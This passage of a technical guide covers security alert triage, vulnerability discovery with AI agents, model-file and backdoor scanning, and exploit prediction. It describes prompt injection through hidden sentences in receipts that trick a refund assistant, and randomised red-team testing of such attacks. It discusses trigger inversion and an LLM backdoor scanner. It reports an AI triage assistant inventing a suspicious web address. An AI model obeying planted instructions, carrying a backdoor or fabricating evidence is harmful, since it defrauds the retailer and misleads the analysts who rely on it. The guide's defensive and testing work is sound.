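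Blocking also shows attackers which messages the detector catches, so they can adjust their next message. Recording a request without blocking it reveals nothing to the attacker, but it doesn't stop the attack.

Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector flags 95% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. After one flagged request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 1%. If the next request is also flagged, the chance rises to 47%. This again assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is not true for an honest seller whose receipts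 all have the same strange footer and set off the detector every time. Waiting also doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one request.

### How overloaded analysts are

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems and sorts the alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined about four years of network alerts from one such centre, a team of nine at a US supercomputing facility. There were 115.6 million alerts in total, and between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Of these, 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched the activity it was written for but there was a legitimate reason for that activity.

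Even 24,000 alerts would take 4,000 hours to investigate at ten minutes each, so nine people can't investigate them individually. Since 2020, the centre has handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the sender's address.

Counting alerts also overstates the number of separate events. Although 0.01% of the total is more than 11,000 alerts, the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in the period. In one attack, an intruder took over a server through a misconfigured database and used it to try passwords elsewhere, which caused 1,069 alerts of a single type. Combining all alerts about one machine or account into a single case saves a lot of work.

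*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who read them. Its 52 participants, recruited at a university, judged simulated alerts about logins from two distant places. In one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other, 86% were. (The paper calls this share the "false alarm rate", which is different from the false positive rate.) The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they recognised.

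Median precision fell from 80% to 33%, and the paper concludes that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. But most of this drop follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who recognised 83% of attacks and wrongly escalated 21% of false alarms would have a precision of 80% in the group with a lower share of false alarms and 39% in the other, with no change in judgement. The median share of correct decisions was similar in both groups, at 74% and 76%. The extra time is therefore better evidence of harm than the lower precision. Each session lasted only about an hour, so the experiment can't show how months of false alarms affect people.

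Teams overloaded with alerts often add exceptions to their rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Unlike dismissing a single alert, narrowing a rule affects all future cases. If the retailer stops checking receipts from marketplace sellers because they cause too many false alarms, a thief can avoid the check by registering as a seller. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date.

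### Language models that sort alerts

Language models could take over some of this work, and several vendors say their products do, but independent evidence from working security teams is scarce. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that two doctoral students built while working as analysts at a university's security operations centre. The assistant looks up evidence in the centre's logs and drafts a report, but can't change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026.

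The analysts kept at least some of the draft text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with the assistant's verdict in only 67% of cases. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule about a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the assistant had no way to look this up. In another case, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

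Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their investigation time. This figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long they took without the assistant, and they chose which alerts to use it on. One of the three took a median of 20.6 minutes per alert with the assistant, but had estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't show whether the analysts missed more or fewer attacks with the assistant.

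In interviews with 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Their main concern was that people would rely on the models too much.

Laboratory results support this caution. Tsegai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack and let it search the surrounding logs. All five ways of organising the investigation missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. A major reason was that the model treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. In one version, the review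 corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless ones, much like the second check in the worked example.

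However, the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they tested it on. The sample was also unusually easy to sort. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have outperformed AIDA. Nobody would have known this in advance, but it makes the 3.1% figure poor evidence of how AIDA would perform elsewhere.

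Other tests contain far too many attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms, but the test included only 80 false alarms, alongside 55 real attacks. Even a perfect score on 80 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 3.7%, which would mean about 370 false alerts a day in the worked example.

### Handing an alert to an investigator

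An alert has to contain enough for somebody who didn't build the detector to act on it. For the retailer, it might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | 14 refunds of $200 to one card between 02:10 and 03:05 |
| What is normal | At most one refund a month to any card |
| Why the detector raised the alert | The same hidden sentence in all 14 receipts |
| Probability and amount at stake | 40%, with $2,800 already paid |
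| Past results | 6 of the last 20 alerts of this type were attacks |
| Versions | Detector 3.2, its threshold, and the assistant's model version |
| Original records | Links to the conversations, receipts and payments |
| Gaps | Payment company's log for the last hour not yet available |
| Action so far | Refunds to this card on hold since 03:06 |
| Decision needed | Keep or lift the hold by 04:00 |

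The links to original records may matter most. At first, the university's assistant gave its findings only as text, and analysts used it on three alerts in more than four weeks. Once it attached screenshots of the pages it had looked up, they used it on 105 more. Other things changed in the same period, but the analysts had said they wanted to see the sources. Explanations alone may not be enough. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a tool that explained its decisions but was little used and did not make analysts more accurate.

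At the NIST workshops, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, according to Rao and colleagues. Before switching the detector on, the retailer should write a plan covering who decides on each type of alert, how soon, and what happens if that person doesn't answer. A security analyst would normally decide whether the refunds are fraudulent, while a data scientist explains the score. If neither responds by 04:00, the hold should stay in place, because lifting it could lose the retailer money permanently, while keeping it only delays honest refunds.

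Closed alerts, unlike escalated ones, usually don't get a second look, so whoever closes an alert should record what makes it harmless, for example that the card belongs to a business customer who returned 14 kettles. Writing "found nothing suspicious" is not enough if the payment log was missing.

### Keeping the evidence

An investigation can last longer than the logs are kept. In the records that Yang and colleagues studied, analysts detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. Six weeks after the database break-in of November 2021, analysts restored a copy of the server to examine it. If the retailer deletes its logs after 30 days, it should copy the relevant records to separate storage as soon as an alert becomes a case.

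The copy should include the original receipt file and its hash, the full conversation, the tool calls, the detector's score and the versions of all models involved. The team should also log who opens or moves the evidence, since a bank or a court may ask whether anyone could have altered it.

AIDA stores its investigations in a ledger that agents can add to but not overwrite. The ledger contains the evidence, each proposed verdict, the objections to it and the final decision. Human investigators could keep the same kind of record. If they first blame a customer and later discover that someone stole the customer's password, the record should keep both conclusions and the evidence that changed their minds.

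### Using verdicts as labels

The team can use the analysts' verdicts to recalibrate and retrain the detector. The retailer should at least separate successful attacks, failed attempts, benign triggers, detector errors and unresolved cases, because "real" and "false" are too crude as labels. Yang and colleagues argue that mixing failed attempts and benign triggers with the other categories makes it harder to train a model to recognize successful attacks.

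Reports can also make verdicts look more certain than they were. In 26 of the 108 university cases, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Many of these deletions may have been justified, but a model trained on the reports couldn't distinguish a well-founded "benign" from a guess. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns to imitate analysts' decisions and automatically dismisses clearly benign alerts. Any system trained this way can also learn the analysts' mistakes and dismiss the alerts that would reveal them.

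Analysts label only what the detector flagged, which creates a more serious bias. In the worked example, five attacks a day raise no alert. If the team counts every unflagged request as harmless, its records will show that the detector catches 100% of attacks, and any retraining will use those five as examples of harmless requests. Automatic blocking causes a similar problem, since nobody learns whether a blocked customer was honest. Instead of blocking every such request, the retailer can send a small random share to an analyst and hold the refunds in the meantime.

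Checking random unflagged requests would remove the bias in principle, but attacks are too rare for this to work well. Sixty checks a day take ten hours, and the expected number of missed attacks found depends heavily on where the team looks:

- Among all unflagged requests, it would find one about every nine years.
- If four of the five missed attacks are among the 20,000 requests that score just below the threshold, checking only those would find one about every twelve weeks.
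- Among the alerts that the second check dismissed, it would find one about every 17 days.

When the team samples some groups more heavily than others, it must weight the checked requests to correct its estimates. If it checks 60 of 20,000 borderline requests, each checked request counts as about 333. Without these weights, the retrained detector would treat borderline requests as far more common than they are.

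Most labels for missed attacks will have to come from outside the detector, such as from customers' complaints, banks' fraud reports and the payment company's records. Four of the 11 successful attacks at the supercomputing facility could not be detected from its network alerts, so a detector trained only on those alerts would have had no examples of them. The retailer should keep the original requests and their scores so it can add these labels when they arrive.

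## Finding vulnerabilities in models and their software

The retailer's own testers can check whether a receipt can trick its assistant, or a malformed image can crash its photograph service, without waiting for an alert. The two problems need very different repairs. The crash probably comes from a missing check in an image library, which a programmer can add in a line or two. The assistant follows instructions in receipts because of billions of numbers inside the model, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, although retraining may make the problem rarer.

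Software flaws can be in the program that loads the model file, the serving framework that passes requests to the model, or the tools an agent uses. For example, a refund tool has a software flaw if it doesn't check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, even if only a language model ever calls the tool. Fixing this flaw also limits what an attacker can gain by tricking the model.

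### Fuzzing and static analysis

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid files, changes some bytes at random and runs the program on the result. If a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file triggered, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Testers usually add a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Each alarm comes with a file that reproduces the fault, so false alarms are rare.

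A fuzzer can find a flaw only by producing an input that triggers it. Researchers have fuzzed the video library FFmpeg heavily, yet one flaw remained in it for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw. The code fails only on a video frame with an extremely unusual structure, which random changes almost never produce.

Static analysis examines code without running it. One common form traces data from an untrusted source to an operation where it could do harm. At the retailer, it could list every place where a customer's file name ends up in a system command. Static analysis also covers code that no test has run. But it often misses checks elsewhere in the code that make an operation safe, so programmers get long lists of warnings about harmless code.

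### Classifiers of vulnerable code

A learned classifier estimates the probability that a function, a named block of code, contains a flaw. Such classifiers used to score well, but Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that much of this success came from bad data.

Researchers had mostly collected code changes that fixed security flaws and labelled every function they touched as vulnerable. Programmers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same change, so many labels were wrong. In a manual check of BigVul, a popular dataset, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. In addition, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were exact copies of training examples.

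Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection called PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They removed duplicates, and labelled a function vulnerable only if either the fix changed no other function or the official description of the flaw pointed to it. Manual checks found 86% to 92% of these labels correct, depending on the rule. They trained models on older code and tested them on newer code. The table shows F1 scores for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

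| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.68 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.03 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.18 |

People usually quote the drop to 0.03, but it partly reflects training on wrong labels. The fairer figure is 0.18, which is still very poor. With the threshold set to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%, StarCoder2 missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions. If one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, only about 2% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable.

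The researchers also tested the models on 564 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labelled both harmless in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than guessing, even when prompted to reason step by step.

These results are from 2024, and the models tested are now old. But one obstacle had little to do with model quality. Whether a function is vulnerable can depend on what other functions pass to it, and a classifier that reads one function at a time lacks that information. An agent can look for it by opening the other files and running the program.

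### Agents that test their own guesses

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested such systems on real open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that the systems had to work without human help and that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly.

For the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the seven finalists found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Some accounts say the finalists found 77%, because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. The 86% combines the results of all seven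 systems, so it doesn't show how many flaws any one of them would find.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws.

Each successful task cost about $152 on average. Of the $359,000 spent in total, only $82,000 went on language models and the rest on other computing. This fits what DARPA's programme manager told Cybersecurity Dive, that teams had combined language models with traditional ways of analysing code by running it and reading it.

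In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first, an effort it calls Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's own researchers searched for flaws:

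1. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws.
3. Separate agents each took a different file, starting with the highest rated, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw.
4. Each agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to confirm or reject the guess.
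5. The agent reported either that it had found nothing, or a flaw together with an input that demonstrated it.
6. Another copy of the model judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

The fourth step is the main difference from a classifier, because a wrong guess usually fails when the agent tests it. In one comparison, researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while two older Claude models caused about 250 to 275 each.

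A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so a company should budget for the whole search.

Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, partly because a memory checker can confirm them. An older Claude model sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports of such errors, and all were real. But if the retailer's order tool shows one customer another customer's address, nothing crashes and a memory checker raises no alarm, so the testers have to define the failure themselves. They could create two accounts and treat any answer to one account that contains the other's data as proof of a flaw.

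Agents can also reproduce flaws that are already public. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) reproduced 409 of 603 known flaws at about $1.50 each. It did so in small applications generated for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that anyone could trigger the flaws in a particular company's product.

### How many reports are real

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of these. There are more details about the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

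| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, though "valid" includes flaws that were already known and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The programme also prioritises the most serious findings, so this rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check.

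The model's severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity, so about three in ten of the real flaws were milder than the model had claimed. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but that rate now seems too optimistic to apply to the rest of the findings.

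The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have published their own verdicts. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the first Mythos scan had found exactly one. In November, a newer Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the result:

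- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three weren't bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The 11% is low partly because the project has been raising its requirements for what counts as a vulnerability. These reports also came straight from the scanner, so they can't be compared directly with the 94.2%. Even so, the meaning of a claim that 90% of a tool's findings are "true positives" depends on what the seller counts as true.

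The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by that point. Stenberg attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, so a memory checker would probably have missed most of the rest.

Duplicate findings are another problem. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. In September, VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells vulnerability data, found only two entries marked as duplicates among 2,736. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's next count in November, when 1,654 of 7,349 entries were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Duplicates and withdrawn entries together made up 28% of the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that many reported findings duplicated its other findings,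 and that it has stopped counting them. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, but a maintainer may have had to read about it twice.

### The backlog of fixes

Open-source maintainers were complaining about AI-written vulnerability reports before Mythos existed. Curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because it was getting so many worthless reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the complaint has since changed. More of the reports are now correct, but there are too many of them. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70.

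Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. A high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and many projects have very few people to do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among 5,276 ledger entries, or 4%. The two figures come from different records, and the ledger may not show every fix yet. Both percentages understate how many flaws will eventually be fixed, because the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since September and many reports were only weeks old. Still, VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes marked in that period.

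In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and promised to shift support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A patch then has to reach the companies that use the software. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites research in which serious flaws in applications and their interfaces took an average of about 55 days to fix.

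If the retailer's two programmers can fix ten flaws a week, a scanner that finds 200 a week mostly adds to the backlog. Deciding which flaws to fix first is a separate prediction problem. Any scanner the retailer uses should produce short reports, each with an input that reproduces the fault and a proposed patch. Stenberg complains that the AI reports he gets are far too long and that most of their suggested patches needed more human work.

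### Flaws in AI software

None of the CVEs that Anthropic had published by 2 November is in a machine learning framework, but the details of most findings are still secret, and some may be in such frameworks. Two of the libraries with published CVEs, ImageMagick and libvips, process images, and the retailer's photograph service could easily depend on one of them.

Attackers can also tamper with AI software after its developers have written it. Kumari describes how attackers got into the system that builds Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, in December 2024 and added malicious code to the packages that users download. Four releases had to be removed. Searching the library's source code for flaws would not have revealed code added during the build, and the package would have matched the publisher's hash because the publisher's own system produced it. Building the package independently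 from the source and comparing the two versions would have been more likely to reveal the added code.

### Scanning model files

Pickle files can contain commands as well as numbers. A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would call when opened. The retailer's photograph model should need only functions that rebuild tables of numbers. If the file would also start another program or open a network connection, nobody should load it.

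Some scanners compare the functions with a list of dangerous ones, and miss any dangerous function that isn't on the list. A list of permitted functions is safer but will block some unusual, harmless models. A damaged file can also get past a scanner that stops with an error, if the software that loads models still runs the commands before the damaged part. The retailer should therefore reject any file that the scanner can't finish checking.

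It is better to avoid the problem by using a format such as safetensors, which stores the model's numbers and their names but no commands. Converting an old file may involve opening it, so the conversion should happen on an isolated machine. The program that reads the new format can still have memory errors, and a fuzzer is a good way to find them.

### Scanning models for backdoors

A team that has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, but the retailer has only the finished photograph model. One way to check the model itself is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. For each answer the model can give, software searches for the smallest change that, when applied to almost any picture, produces that answer. A backdoor trains the model to respond to a small trigger, so the attacker's chosen answer should need an unusually small change.

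Suppose a model sorts photographs into seven kinds of goods, and the smallest changes for each kind affect 12, 280, 290, 300, 310, 320 and 330 pixels. The median is 300 and the median absolute deviation is 20. The robust z-score for the first kind is 0.6745 × (12 − 300) / 20 = −9.7, so somebody should inspect those 12 pixels. They may be harmless, for example if nearly every photograph of a kettle in the training data had the same small logo in one corner.

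The other main approach, weight analysis, trains a classifier on the parameters of many clean and backdoored models so that it can tell the two kinds apart. The classifier is quick to run, but someone first has to produce all those models, and it may not work on a model with a design different from theirs.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on both approaches in its TrojAI programme. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme also drew attention to "natural" trojans, which are patterns that act like triggers although nobody planted them. An attacker could use these patterns just as well as planted triggers, so it is hard even to define a false alarm.

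In the programme's test sets, typically about half the models had backdoors. If a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, 95% of the models it flags in such a test set have a backdoor. In a public repository where one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, only about 2% of flagged models do. False alarms hardly matter to a company that downloads three models a year, because it can choose another model, but a repository that scans a million models would have about 50,000 false alarms.

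Trigger inversion is harder for language models because they can produce any text, so there is no short list of answers to try. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, tests whether any fragment changes the model's internal activity and output as a trigger would, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the model's parameters, so the retailer can't use it on a model it reaches only through an API. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it could miss a backdoor that makes a coding agent write insecure code in many different ways.

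### Testing behaviour as sampling

Most weaknesses in a model's behaviour are unintentional, unlike backdoors. Testers find them by trying attacks. If they choose the attacks at random from a defined set, they can also estimate how much they have missed.

For example, the retailer's software could build each test by randomly choosing a type of document, a language, a place to hide the instruction, and a goal, such as a refund or someone else's address. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one attempt per attack isn't enough. If an attack works 2% of the time, testers need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

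Staff then sort the failures into kinds, such as "refund after an instruction in a product name". Suppose 2,000 tests reveal many kinds of failure, 12 of which occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

This works because a test chosen at random from the 2,000 can be treated as if it hadn't been run yet. It would reveal a new kind of failure only if it produced a kind that none of the other 1,999 tests did, which is true of exactly 12 tests. Kinds of failure seen dozens of times don't affect the estimate, however serious they are.

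The estimate is uncertain because 12 is a small number. If another five kinds occurred exactly twice, the standard error is about √(12 + 2 × 5) / 2,000, or 0.23 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be from 0.1% to 1.1%. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the failures. If they decide that the 12 kinds seen once are six kinds seen twice each, the estimate falls to zero.

The retailer can use the 0.6% to decide whether more tests of the same sort are worth the money. Another 1,000 would reveal at most six new kinds of failure on average, and probably fewer, because some tests would reveal the same new kind. If each test costs $2 to run and check, each new kind would cost at least $333 to find, on average.

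The estimate applies only to tests chosen in the same way and run on the same version of the system. If attackers chose their attacks as the retailer's software does, 100 attacks a day would be expected to produce about four failures of an unfamiliar kind each week. But real attackers modify attacks that nearly worked and repeat those that succeeded. If one thief discovers a failure that occurs once in 100,000 random tests and tells others, every attack the next week could exploit it.

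The retailer's human testers should work like those thieves and follow up anything promising. The Good–Turing calculation must exclude their results, because their tests aren't random draws. If they find three failures in a week that never appeared in the 2,000 random tests, the 0.6% estimate may still be right for random tests, but it doesn't predict what a determined attacker will find.

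## Predicting which known vulnerabilities will be exploited

The retailer's two programmers can fix ten flaws a week, and many of the flaws on their list are in other people's software. Most of those have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). No company runs all the affected software, but most still can't keep up. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median repair rate was 15.5% of open vulnerabilities a month. Attackers exploit only a small share of CVEs, so the order in which a company fixes them matters a great deal.

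### Severity and likelihood

Many companies rank vulnerabilities by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas. For a flaw that affects only the program it is in, version 3.1 works like this:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

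impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the standard assigns a number to each possible answer. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw to gain full control of the program, without a login or any action by a user. The flaw's exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Every flaw that fits this description scores 9.8, whether attackers use it daily or have never tried it.

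Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity against each published CVE in the next 30 days. Empirical Security, a company co-founded by one of the system's creators, generates the scores, and FIRST publishes them for free.

CVSS and EPSS scores work best together. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* suggests that a flaw with a high CVSS score and a very low EPSS score can probably be patched after one of medium severity with an EPSS score of 0.7.

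### How EPSS works

Jacobs and colleagues describe version 3, which used 1,477 variables. Most of these identify the vendor. The others include whether exploit code is available on GitHub or in Metasploit (a toolkit for breaking into systems), how often people have mentioned the CVE on Twitter, the type of flaw, the words in its description, its CVSS ratings and its age.

The model is a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts CVEs with yes-or-no tests, such as whether public exploit code exists, and the training software builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

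The ground truth comes from security companies' sensors, including decoy computers that attract attackers. F5 Labs, which supplies some of the data, names Cisco, Fortinet and GreyNoise among the other contributors. Any recorded attempt counts as exploitation, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs, or 6.4%.

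For the main test, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data up to October 2022, scored every CVE as of 1 December, and compared the scores with exploitation activity over the next 30 days. The training data was therefore older than the test data, as a realistic test requires.

FIRST updates the scores daily because the inputs change, but the model changes much less often. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, found the same model identifier in every daily file they used from March 2025 to April 2026. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the accuracy of version 3 declined slightly and slowly over two years.

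A new model can also change scores overnight. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows a score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 replaced version 4, and cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows a rise from 0.09% to 0.69% the same day. The new model is a more likely explanation than attackers suddenly becoming interested in both flaws. A team that fixes everything above a set score should check its threshold whenever the version changes.

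### Spending a fixed repair budget

EPSS's developers call recall "coverage" and precision "efficiency":

coverage = exploited CVEs that the team fixed / all exploited CVEs

efficiency = exploited CVEs that the team fixed / all CVEs that the team fixed

Suppose the retailer has 400 open CVEs and can fix 40 a month. It sorts them by EPSS score, which is a probability, and adds up the scores. If the top 40 add up to 9 and the other 360 to 3, attackers should exploit about 12 in the next month, 9 of them in the top 40. Fixing those 40 would give an expected coverage of 9 / 12, or 75%, and an efficiency of 9 / 40, or 22.5%. If the next 40 add up to 1.5, fixing those too would raise coverage to 87.5% but lower efficiency to about 13%. The retailer can then decide whether fixing an expected 1.5 more exploited flaws is worth 40 more repairs.

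This calculation requires calibrated probabilities, and in the developers' test, version 3's scores closely matched the observed rates. But the scores estimate the chance that a flaw will be exploited somewhere in the world. If outsiders can't reach the retailer's copy of a program, the retailer may be able to delay fixing a flaw in it despite a high score.

The developers' own tests show a large advantage over CVSS. Effort is the share of all CVEs that a team would have to fix.

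| Test | Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CVSS of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| December 2022 | Highest EPSS scores (version 3) | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| 2025 | CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| 2025 | Highest EPSS scores (version 4) | 6% | about the same | 47% |

The efficiency of 24.1% is close to the maximum for that much effort, because the test had so few exploited CVEs that even a perfect ranking would have reached only about 27%.

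GitHub (2024) displays EPSS scores in its security advisories as both probabilities and percentiles, which are easy to confuse. In the December 2022 test, a CVE at about the 93rd percentile had an EPSS probability of only about 9%.

### What the version 5 figures measure

Empirical Security (2026) announced version 5 of EPSS in May 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it a score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. These are the developer's own measurements, and it doesn't name the metric, saying only that random guessing would score around 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

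The metric is almost certainly the area under the precision–recall curve, which the developers also used for version 3. To draw this curve, they calculate precision and recall at every possible threshold. A random ranking has about the same precision at every threshold, equal to the base rate, so the area under its curve is the base rate too. Guessing would score 0.5 on ROC AUC, whereas 0.025 fits the company's statement that attackers exploit about 1 in 40 CVEs. (The company says that only 1 in 40 is "ever" exploited, but Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* mentions more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, or nearly 6% of those published. The 1 in 40 probably refers to the test period.)

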